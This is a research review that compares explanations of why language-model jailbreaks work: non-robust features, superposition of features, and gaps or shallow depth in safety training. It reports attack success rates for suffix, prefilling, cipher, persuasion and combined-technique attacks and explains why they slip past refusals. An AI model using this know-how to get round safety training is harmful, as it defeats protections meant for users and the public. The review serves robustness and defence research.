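A single word can be a brittle feature. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, studied models that judge whether a second sentence follows from the first. They searched for words that would mislead the models when added to the start of the second sentence. When the second sentence did follow, adding any one of the five best words cut accuracy from about 90% to below 2%, including in a model they hadn't used in the search.

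These words closely matched the ones that appeared most often with the target label in the training data. Wallace and colleagues then chose words directly from those statistics, without a search. Three of them reduced one model's accuracy to between 1% and 4%. Adding a negation can change a sentence's meaning, so some of these answers may not be errors, but one of the three words was an ordinary noun. A pattern in the data therefore predicted a successful attack, which is close to the evidence we would want for jailbreaks.

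The same check mostly failed for models that find answers to questions in a passage. Some words in the successful triggers never occurred near the right kind of answer in the training data. Triggers built from the words most strongly associated with that kind of answer did little better than inserting the false answer alone. Word order also mattered, so any brittle pattern these triggers exploit is more complicated than word counts.

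*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) assumes that text classifiers use non-robust features and tries to filter them out by limiting how much information reaches the final decision. On film reviews, accuracy under one word-replacement attack rose from 0.8% to 52.2%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 91.5%. This success doesn't establish the account, because one would expect removing predictive features to reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat, unless the remaining features carried the same information.

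For a jailbreak, the label is whether the model refuses or complies. A non-robust feature would be one that usually accompanies compliance in the training conversations and that an attacker can add without making the request less harmful. A request for a numbered list or a short program might qualify, if most such requests in training were harmless. A fictional setting might also qualify, which would extend the account to some role-play jailbreaks.

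The definition also needs a limit on what the attacker may change. If an attacker may rewrite the whole prompt, almost any feature of its wording becomes non-robust, so the term no longer separates robust features from non-robust ones. Limiting the attacker to a suffix of fixed length preserves this distinction.

### Suffixes read as features

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for such features directly. They collected sets of harmless requests whose answers were all in one style, either verse or a point-by-point layout, and derived from each set a suffix that brings out that style. They then added the suffixes to 520 harmful requests and had GPT-4-turbo judge the answers.

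On Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the layout and verse suffixes each produced their style in about 87% of responses to harmless requests. The layout suffix also succeeded on 67.8% of harmful requests, while the verse suffix succeeded on none. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, the layout suffix succeeded on 88.3% of harmful requests and the verse suffix on 66.8%. A suffix derived entirely from harmless data can therefore weaken refusal, but the verse suffix's failure on Llama 2 shows that carrying a strong feature isn't enough.

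The account could explain the difference if point-by-point answers in Llama 2's training conversations are compliant more often than answers in verse. To confirm that, someone would have to count how often answers in each style are compliant, much as Wallace and colleagues counted words.

Zhao and colleagues also derived suffixes from harmful requests and answers and added them to harmless requests. Some suffixes made the model respond in a recognisable style, such as simple programming or constant repetition. Others had no visible effect. Zhao and colleagues say this could mean either that these suffixes carry no feature or that people fail to recognise it. The second possibility makes the claim hard to refute, since any meaningless suffix could carry a feature nobody can see.

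Measuring a model's representations can avoid this problem. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tracks named concepts inside several models and finds that nonsense suffixes consistently shift the representation of a request toward concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. One of the three largest shifts in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, was toward fulfilling requests written in cipher. The shifts appear before the model starts to answer, so they aren't simply a product of the harmful text it then writes. The suffixes evidently carry meaning for the models, but the result doesn't show that these concepts predicted compliance in the training data. Accounts based on the network's internal workings could explain the result equally well.

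A version of the relabelling experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could add to each request a suffix that reverses one model's decision to refuse or comply, label the request with the reversed decision, and train a second model on the results. If the suffixes carry real patterns from the data, the second model should classify unaltered requests better than chance, even though its training labels contradicted the visible content of the requests.

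### What the account predicts for jailbreaks

Suffixes should transfer best between models that learned similar patterns, whether from the same text, similar safety training or each other's outputs. Similar size or design should matter less. The finding by Springer and colleagues also implies that a slightly hardened model should be a better source of transferable suffixes than an unhardened one. Suffixes that fail to transfer should resemble Nakkiran's examples, and a second model trained on them should learn nothing that generalizes.

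One suffix should work on many requests, because a useful feature predicts compliance across the data as a whole. The suffix should also have a consistent effect on harmless requests, as the layout suffix did. It should work less well where the training conversations did not follow the pattern, for example on topics where the model learned to refuse numbered lists as firmly as anything else.

The account is much less specific about scaling. Larger models trained in the ordinary way should stay vulnerable, since greater capacity lets them learn more predictive patterns and nothing in the training discourages brittle ones. The account doesn't predict whether attack success should rise or fall with model size, or exactly how it should change with attacker effort, though a longer suffix leaves room for more patterns. It does predict a side effect of making a model more resistant. If safety training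 removes the model's reliance on brittle signs of a harmless request, it should become worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones and, unless it has learned better signs, refuse more of the harmless ones.

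## The account from features sharing dimensions inside the network

This account traces adversarial examples to how a network stores what it has learned, whereas the account from brittle patterns traces them to the training data. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the network may need to represent many thousands of features. In superposition, the network fits them in by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose an input that makes many of them add up.

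### How overlapping features interfere

Suppose every feature i has a direction vᵢ of length one, and an input has that feature with strength aᵢ. The layer's representation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength. Measuring how far the representation points along feature j's direction gives

readout of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i,

where vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The readout ought to equal aⱼ, and the rest is interference.

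Interference is usually small because most features are absent from most inputs. A page about tax law has nothing to do with dog breeds or chess openings, so only a few terms in the sum are nonzero. A network can also learn a threshold below which it ignores a readout.

An attacker can defeat both protections. Suppose a layer treats a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, and 100 other features overlap with it, half by 0.1 and half by −0.1. An ordinary input that lacks the feature but has three of the others at strength 1 gives a readout of at most 0.3, which the layer correctly ignores. The attacker raises each positively overlapping feature by 0.06 and lowers each negatively overlapping one by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.006 to the readout, but together they add 0.6, so the layer treats the missing feature as present.

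This is the same addition as in the linear explanation, with overlaps in place of weights, but this account also gives a cause for the overlaps. A layer that holds more features than dimensions can't avoid them. If n features are directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between a feature and all n features, itself included, add up to at least n/m on average. An attacker who can change the feature strengths by a total length of e can shift that feature's readout by e times the square root of that sum. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical shift is at least e × √5, or about 2.2 times what the attacker could achieve without overlap.

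### Evidence from toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first connected superposition to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two dimensions, how the network stored the features depended on how often they were active. When all five were usually active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

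In a network without superposition, a feature's reconstruction depends only on that feature's own value. With superposition, every overlapping feature also affects it a little, and an attacker can exploit those small effects. Elhage and colleagues let an attacker change each input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data would not necessarily reduce this vulnerability, because overlapping directions can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

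*Toy Models of Superposition* is cautious about how far its findings on adversarial examples apply to practical networks, but it lists several predictions that would follow if superposition were their main cause. Robust networks should perform worse, since they would have to give up some features, and they should be easier to interpret. Attacks should transfer between networks if the features that tend to occur together determine how feature directions are arranged.

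In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the connection in both directions. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied superposition by changing how often features were active. Under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, features per dimension correlated with vulnerability at about 0.99. A more standard attack gave the same trend, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, not create it.

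Adversarial training on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs reduced both the models' vulnerability and their number of features per dimension. Features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary models as in the adversarially trained ones. Some adversarially trained models were more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

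Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training removes the non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the network's dimensions. In a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every setting. But the design made this result likely, because the attacks were at least four times as large as the largest value a weak feature could take and could easily overwrite any of them.

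### Measuring superposition in a real network

No one knew how to directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making the network more robust reduces superposition. They had to measure superposition indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a long list. If many features overlap, a few directions should rebuild the activations less accurately.

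The autoencoders made smaller errors on networks trained to resist larger attacks, as the account predicts. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of a cause other than reduced superposition, and they argue that this surprising prediction counts in the account's favor even if someone later finds another cause. They also expected attacks to activate many features at once. In the last stage of the network, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128.

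Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition differently and got a different result. They calculated each feature's share of the total activity and took e^H, where H is the entropy of those shares, as the effective number of features. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, they count as only 1.2. When the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, adversarial training increased this number while making the network more robust. The number fell when the task was harder or the network smaller. Either the simple form of the account is wrong or at least one of the two measures doesn't track superposition well.

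Gorton and Lewis also try to explain the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which a network trained on altered images with misleading labels learned to recognise real animals. They suggest that the alterations combine features that are useful in themselves but interfere with the target class. They did not test this, and the explanation is incomplete. Features that happen to overlap with "cat" in one network shouldn't help another network recognise real cats, unless the overlap reflects something the images have in common.

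### Calculating the best attack in advance

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task that let them derive attacks from the overlaps between features. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The model has to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there are classes. After each attack, the researchers could recalculate the correct label to check that it had not changed, which nobody can do exactly with photographs.

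To move an input from class j to class k, the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ).

For example, three classes might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). To move an input from the first class to the second, the attacker uses the difference (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The formula gives −1 for the first class, +1 for the second and −1.41 for the third. The attacker therefore changes the evidence for the third class most, although it is neither the original answer nor the intended one. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), the formula would give zero and the attack would not affect the evidence for that class.

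Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the predicted direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model is linear and the formula gives the best attack direction for any linear model, whether or not its features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues likewise warn in their 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of vulnerability.

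Removing the overlap is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the model as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the model's answer also altered the correct one. Crowding more classes into two dimensions lowered accuracy under attack from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. The number of classes can't be the whole reason, since a model with ten classes in five dimensions still scored 87.2%.

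### Why shared geometry makes attacks transfer

If an attack depends on overlaps, it should work on a second model that has the same overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the models became by changing which inputs were active together during training. Features that are often active together would often interfere with each other, so training tends to arrange them to limit this interference. When the data contain more of these patterns of joint activity, fewer arrangements are possible.

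For each kind of data, they trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and tried each model's attacks on the others. The similarity figures below compare the overlaps in pairs of models with six classes in two dimensions, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Activity in the training data | Similarity of overlaps | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Every input independent | 0.18 | 5% |
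| Classes active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes active together | 0.92 | 98% |

The first row is as informative as the last because models with the same design, task and kind of data shared almost no attacks when the data did not determine how they arranged their features. Input changes whose effects added up in one model partly cancelled out in another.

Two models can have the same overlaps even if their activations look entirely different. Suppose someone rotates every direction in the three-class example by a quarter turn, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0), and (0.71, −0.71) becomes (0.71, 0.71). The difference between the second and first directions is then (−1, −1), and the formula again gives −1, +1 and −1.41. The rotation changes the activations but not the angles between directions, so the best attack stays the same. Stevinson and colleagues prove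 that this holds for any rotation or reflection, if it applies to both the directions that carry the input into the layer and those that read the classes out. Comparing two networks unit by unit could therefore miss the similarity that matters for transfer.

### Attacks on vision transformers

The same study also tested vision transformers, image classifiers built on the design that most language models use. The researchers inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and compared each attack's side effects with those the overlaps predicted. For example, an attack that made the model label a truck as a car also pushed the image away from "horse" and towards "ship". The researchers left the original and target classes out of the comparison because those classes would have matched trivially.

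The correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89 when the ten CIFAR-10 classes were represented in two dimensions and 0.16 when they were represented in ten. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Two other network designs showed the same trend. So did transformers without a narrow layer when stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) reduced the dimensions they effectively used from 29 to 6.

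Robustness hardly changed, however. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the attack overturned about 80% of correct answers in the narrow network and 85% in the wide one. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that vulnerability isn't simply due to a lack of capacity. But overlap in the last layer also seems to have determined the pattern of a successful attack, not whether it succeeded. Overlap in earlier layers might still explain the vulnerability, since the experiment did not control it.

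Separately trained transformers usually developed similar overlaps, apparently because the same classes were hard to tell apart. But when training started from a network already trained on millions of photographs, accuracy was nearly 100% and the classes spread out evenly, in an order that varied from run to run. If overlaps cause transfer, attacks aimed at that layer should transfer poorly between such networks.

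### Interference in language models

Superposition is hard to avoid in a language model. Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than 128,000 possible tokens from a representation with 4,096 dimensions. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the resulting interference can influence what such models write.

One study used sparse autoencoders to find features in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, and selected pairs with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Strengthening one feature made the model more likely to predict words associated with the other, and the effect increased with the overlap. Some unexpected pairs, such as place names and data types in programming languages, appeared in more than two models.

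They then tested the overlaps shared by the two small models on larger ones. They began prompts with short passages that strongly activated features overlapping with a target, and counted how often words of the target type entered the model's 30 most likely next tokens. Each cell below gives the rate with these passages, followed by the rate with random ones.

| Target | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
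|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 20.8% / 18.2% | 12.7% / 10.7% | 28.2% / 24.5% |
| Numbers | 31.9% / 30.6% | 29.9% / 27.2% | 8.9% / 7.1% |
| Science | 20.1% / 17.9% | 20.4% / 20.2% | 48.2% / 42.2% |

The gains range from 0.3 to 6 percentage points. When the targets were numbers, passages from weakly overlapping features did slightly better than those from strongly overlapping ones in two of the three models. Several other kinds of target showed no clear transfer. The small models' overlaps evidently carry a little information about the larger models.

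Adding vectors directly to the larger models' activations had a much stronger effect than changing the prompts. For locations, names and emotions, it made words of the target type more common among the ten most likely tokens in over 95% of cases. But this method needs access to the model's activations, and in the small models its effect barely depended on how much the features overlapped. It therefore provides less evidence about interference than the prompt results do, even though their effects were weaker.

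Overlapping features that were selected as "unrelated" may also be closer in meaning than that label implies. Gong and colleagues matched strongly and weakly overlapping pairs for similarity of meaning and asked a language model which pair was more closely related. It chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time. So some of the steering may work through real associations between concepts that the matching missed.

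None of these experiments tested refusal. Making a place name more likely as the next word is a much smaller change than making a safety-trained model give a full answer to a harmful request. To test this account on jailbreaks, researchers would have to identify the features that trigger refusal, measure which other features overlap with them, and check whether those overlaps predict which suffixes work.

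### Sufficient but not necessary

Superposition is enough to make toy models vulnerable, but adversarial examples can exist without it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that linear classifiers applied directly to pixels are easy to fool, even though they have no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, which may not be superposition in every network.

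Shi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether superposition is necessary for vulnerability in deep networks generally, or how often it is the cause. They point out that the toy experiment in which no attacks succeeded removed overlap by adding dimensions, which also gave the model more capacity. A decisive experiment would reduce overlap in a network of fixed size, preserve its performance on ordinary inputs, and test whether attacks became harder. They found no study that had done this.

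Some researchers have begun work on the first part of that experiment. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) studies how to reduce interference between features in language models, so that editing one feature doesn't change the others. The goal is more precise editing rather than resistance to attacks, but the same methods might eventually allow a direct test.

Measuring the result would still be difficult. A sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several or merge several into one, so the number of directions it finds isn't a reliable count of the features the network stores. Shi and colleagues also describe autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points but that scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. This weakens both measurements of superposition in real networks, regardless of their results.

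### What the account predicts for jailbreaks

A suffix should transfer between two models to the extent that their features overlap in the same way, even if their activations look unrelated. Training the models on similar text should increase transfer, because which features occur together in the text limits how a model can arrange them. But even with similar text, two models of different widths may have to pack the same features differently, and would then share fewer suffixes than the account from brittle patterns predicts.

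This account offers a reason why suffixes look like gibberish. The features they activate may be unrelated to the request and matter only because they overlap with whatever triggers refusal. In the toy models, training limits interference between features that often occur together. If language models behave similarly, the most useful features for an attacker should be ones that rarely accompany harmful requests in the training data. Features that usually accompany compliance should have no special advantage, although the account from brittle patterns predicts that they would. Shared dimensions explain little about role-play, because a story activates features in fairly ordinary combinations.

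If many requests trigger refusal through the same few features, one suffix should work on many of them, because its overlap with those features doesn't depend on the request. Suppose a model refuses when a refusal readout exceeds 0.5, and a suffix lowers that readout by 0.6. A request that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.3 and is answered, while one that starts at 1.4 falls only to 0.8 and is still refused. The suffix should therefore be less likely to work on requests that trigger refusal more strongly or through other features. A longer suffix should work better because it can activate more features, each of which lowers the readout a little.

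If making a model more resistant to attack removes features, the model should lose some of the abilities that depended on them, unless it had spare capacity.

The account doesn't determine whether larger models should be easier or harder to jailbreak. The attacker's minimum advantage from overlap between features depends on the ratio of features to dimensions, and the numbers of both probably increase with model size. If a model with twice the width stores twice as many features, this advantage stays the same. If it stores four times as many, the advantage grows by about 41%, and if it stores one and a half times as many, the advantage shrinks by about 13%. Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist in large models because text contains a long tail of rare but useful concepts, and a larger model can learn more of them. That argument implies that the number of features grows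 with model size, but not whether it grows faster or slower than the width.

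## The account from gaps in safety training

This account applies only to models trained to refuse, whereas the previous three could apply to almost any neural network. On this view, pretraining gave the model the ability to answer, and safety training left gaps that still let a user use that ability.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) propose in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails in two ways, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

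### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals sometimes conflict. For example, a model trained to translate faithfully and never swear would have to break one of these rules if a user asked it to translate a sailor's curse. A jailbreak that uses competing objectives creates a similar conflict by wording a harmful request so that refusing would go strongly against the model's other training.

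Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. The method behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, penalises a model for moving far from its pretrained predictions and rewards it for predicting ordinary text well. Safety therefore competes with the pretraining objective even during safety training.

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues call the resulting failure mismatched generalization, and Anwar and colleagues later gave the same cause for attacks through encodings and rare languages. Suppose a developer uses only English conversations to teach a model to end every answer about medicines with "ask your pharmacist". A user who asks in Icelandic may get a fluent answer without the advice, because the model learned Icelandic in pretraining but learned to give the advice only in English. This kind of jailbreak works the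 same way, except that the model fails to refuse a harmful request.

In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and labelled the responses by hand, counting any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. With no attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude none. The best methods, which combined several simple ones, succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 84% to Claude. On 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, the best rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude.

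For each model and each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks also worked, though with that many attacks, some of this is due to chance.

These models are long out of date, so the comparisons between attacks now matter more than the success rates. An attack that prescribed how the reply should begin worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the prescribed opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack, which ruled out the usual wording of refusals, worked on 25%, but on none when its instructions were reversed. The competing objectives explanation predicts both differences. On Claude, the first attack failed in both versions, while the second worked on 16% of requests in its original form and on none when reversed.

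### Why safety training has to keep up with capability

The evidence for mismatched generalization came from comparing models. When Wei and colleagues put requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 91% of them, apparently because it couldn't decode them, and complied with 3%. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read the encoding and complied with 34%.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* concludes that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can't block an encoded request that it can't decode. Making models larger would not remove competing objectives, because these come from the training goals. It could also make mismatched generalization worse, because each new ability gives safety training more to cover. The paper notes that GPT-4 couldn't reliably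 follow instructions in one simple letter cipher and suggests that its successor might.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) similarly suggests that attacks through ciphers and rare languages may become more dangerous as models get better at these forms of text, because these attacks often avoided refusal but produced poor answers.

An experiment on later models confirms one part of this account, that capability spreads to new forms of text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, gave jailbroken Claude models multiple-choice science questions in cipher. Complex ciphers reduced accuracy greatly in weaker models and less in stronger ones. In three of the models, the correlation between decoding success and correct answers was 0.79, and the strongest of the three decoded several ciphers that the weakest could not. The experiment did not measure how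 often the models refuse, so it leaves open whether safety training has spread as fast as capability.

### Tests of what safety training covers

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's safety training included, so they can't say in advance which requests are unfamiliar to it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, avoided this problem by doing the safety training themselves. They trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse 5,000 plainly worded harmful requests and to answer 30,000 harmless ones. They tested the models on plain requests and on kinds of attack not included in the training. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same harmful requests but with replies that reasoned about safety before refusing. The table gives attack success rates according to a trained classifier.

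| Form of request | 8B, refusal | 70B, refusal | 8B, reasoning | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompts shared online | 45.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher-themed | 58.0% | 94.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 40.0% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasive | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 38.0% |

As mismatched generalization predicts, the refusal columns show almost no failures on familiar requests and many on unfamiliar ones. Training on more plain requests did not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmful training requests from 800 to 5,000, attacks succeeded more often in four of the eight combinations of unfamiliar attack and model, and less often in the other four.

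The reasoning columns complicate the account. The models there refused far more of the unfamiliar attacks, even though the harmful requests in training were the same and coverage had not improved. A gap therefore depends on what a model learns from its training examples as well as on which examples it sees. The two model sizes are harder to compare because the larger model did worse on two kinds of attack and better on two, and because the researchers adjusted all the weights of the smaller model but used a lighter method for the larger one.

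Wang and colleagues also argue that the refusal-trained models had the knowledge they needed, because sampling up to 128 replies and keeping the safest one greatly reduced attack success. This is weak evidence, since even a model that rarely refuses will usually refuse at least once in so many replies.

*ACTR* (2026) reports a clearer case of knowledge that didn't affect the answer. Some models identified a risk while reasoning in English but then gave an unsafe answer in another language. Training them to connect the identified risk to the answer also made them safer in four languages left out of the training, including Swahili and Bulgarian. Developers may therefore not need to cover every language in safety training.

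Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, present their results as direct support for mismatched generalization. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a model with public weights that OpenAI had trained to reason about safety before answering. They suggest that the model had learned to resist familiar attack techniques one at a time but not in combination. One technique alone had a success rate of 14.3%, and three together reached 71.4%.

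The evidence is weaker than these figures make it look. Shida and colleagues prepared 70 prompts, but the rates they compare are the share of seven harm categories in which an attack succeeded, so the increase is from one category to five. They report only one of the three techniques on its own, and adding the third to the best pair brought no improvement. The other two might have worked nearly as well alone as in combination. They attribute the effect to overloading the model's reasoning, but they did not measure overload. One technique also presents the request as educational, which they give as an example of competing objectives.

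In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the conflict between competing objectives inside two models with about 7 billion parameters. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, during a jailbreak that exploits the habit of continuing a text. They called heads "safety heads" if switching them off made the jailbreak succeed more often, and "continuation heads" if switching them off made it succeed less often.

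Strengthening three safety heads fivefold in Llama 2 reduced jailbreak success on one set of requests from 58% to 16%, while strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 92%. Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by their effect on success, so it isn't surprising that strengthening them had the opposite effect to switching them off. A defence that strengthened safety heads relative to continuation heads was more informative, because it cut success on another set of requests from 26% to 11%, whereas the same procedure with random heads cut it only to 24%. The safety and continuation drives seem to have partly separate mechanisms, at least for this one kind of jailbreak.

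### Safety training a few tokens deep

Gaps can also occur within a single reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how a reply starts. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began its replies to 96.1% of harmful requests with one of two stock refusals. Starting replies with a refusal also made the base model safer, although it had no safety training. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal phrase.

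Qi and colleagues measured how far into an answer safety training changes a model's predictions. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written and, at each token of an answer, compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model with those of its base model. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. In both the Llama and the Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

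A model remains exposed if safety training only makes it less likely to begin a response by complying. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability that harmful content follows it. Suppose training cuts the first probability from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. The product is 0.0009, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. If an attack restores the first probability to 0.5, the probability of a harmful answer rises to 0.45. If training had also cut the second probability to 0.05, the same attack would raise it to only 0.025.

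Qi and colleagues tested this by training the Llama model further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In half of these cases, they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop partway and refuse. They mixed in harmless requests to preserve its other abilities.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
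| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model remained almost as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model instead of 51.8%. The drop in the first two rows is unsurprising, since the new training closely resembled those attacks. The suffix results are a better test of the account, because the training contained no suffixes. Suffix success fell by half or more, so many suffixes must have depended on getting past the opening, but shallow training doesn't explain why 18% or 19% of suffix attacks still succeeded.

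Ordinary training does little to extend safety beyond the opening of a reply, because people who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that learns from its own replies rarely produces a harmful opening it could learn to recover from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same outcome from the mathematics of training. Once a reply has begun, its later tokens are so predictable that they provide little learning signal, whatever the safety objective. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also concludes that the signal weakens at later positions, but attributes this to the longer context they depend on.

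Newer training methods can change this pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training examples and nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models. The models also became more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) moved the effect of safety training to a stage where the model assesses the request and commits to a decision before replying. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, so the model's safety still depended heavily on one point.

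"Shallow" describes only how models behave. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of a reply into the middle of harmful answers. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content more clearly the further the answer had gone. The models still detected the harm, but this did not make them stop.

### A theorem about behaviour that training leaves behind

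Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether any safety training that makes a behaviour rare but not impossible can withstand every prompt. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes these weights by giving evidence about which source the text comes from. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved source multiplies the odds of that source by about e^β on average, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart.

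They prove that some prompt will bring the model's behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved source's level, and that its length in sentences need be only

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β.

Suppose the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of one in a million and β is 5. Each suitable sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, so three sentences make the ill-behaved source about three times as likely as the other source. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives a prompt of four sentences. Safety training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences, because the prompt length depends on the logarithm of α.

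The usual summary of the theorem, that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability, leaves out two assumptions. The ill-behaved source must stay ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from the well-behaved one as the text gets longer. A model that produced a harmful sentence at random once in a million sentences, regardless of the prompt, would satisfy neither. Its harmful behaviour would have a non-zero probability, but no prompt could make it more likely. The theorem also places no limit on how strange the prompt may be, although the proof builds its prompt from sentences that the ill-behaved source would write.

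Nobody can extract such sources from a real model, so as a substitute Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to be disagreeable. They then used its sentences as prompts for the original. Their estimates implied that about three sentences should change the original's behaviour, and the number actually needed was similar. They also estimated β to be about five times higher in the chat model than in its base model, which suggests that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. Being disagreeable is very different from giving a detailed answer to a harmful request, so many-shot attacks, which fill a long prompt with examples of compliance, are a closer practical test.

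### Whether the account could be wrong

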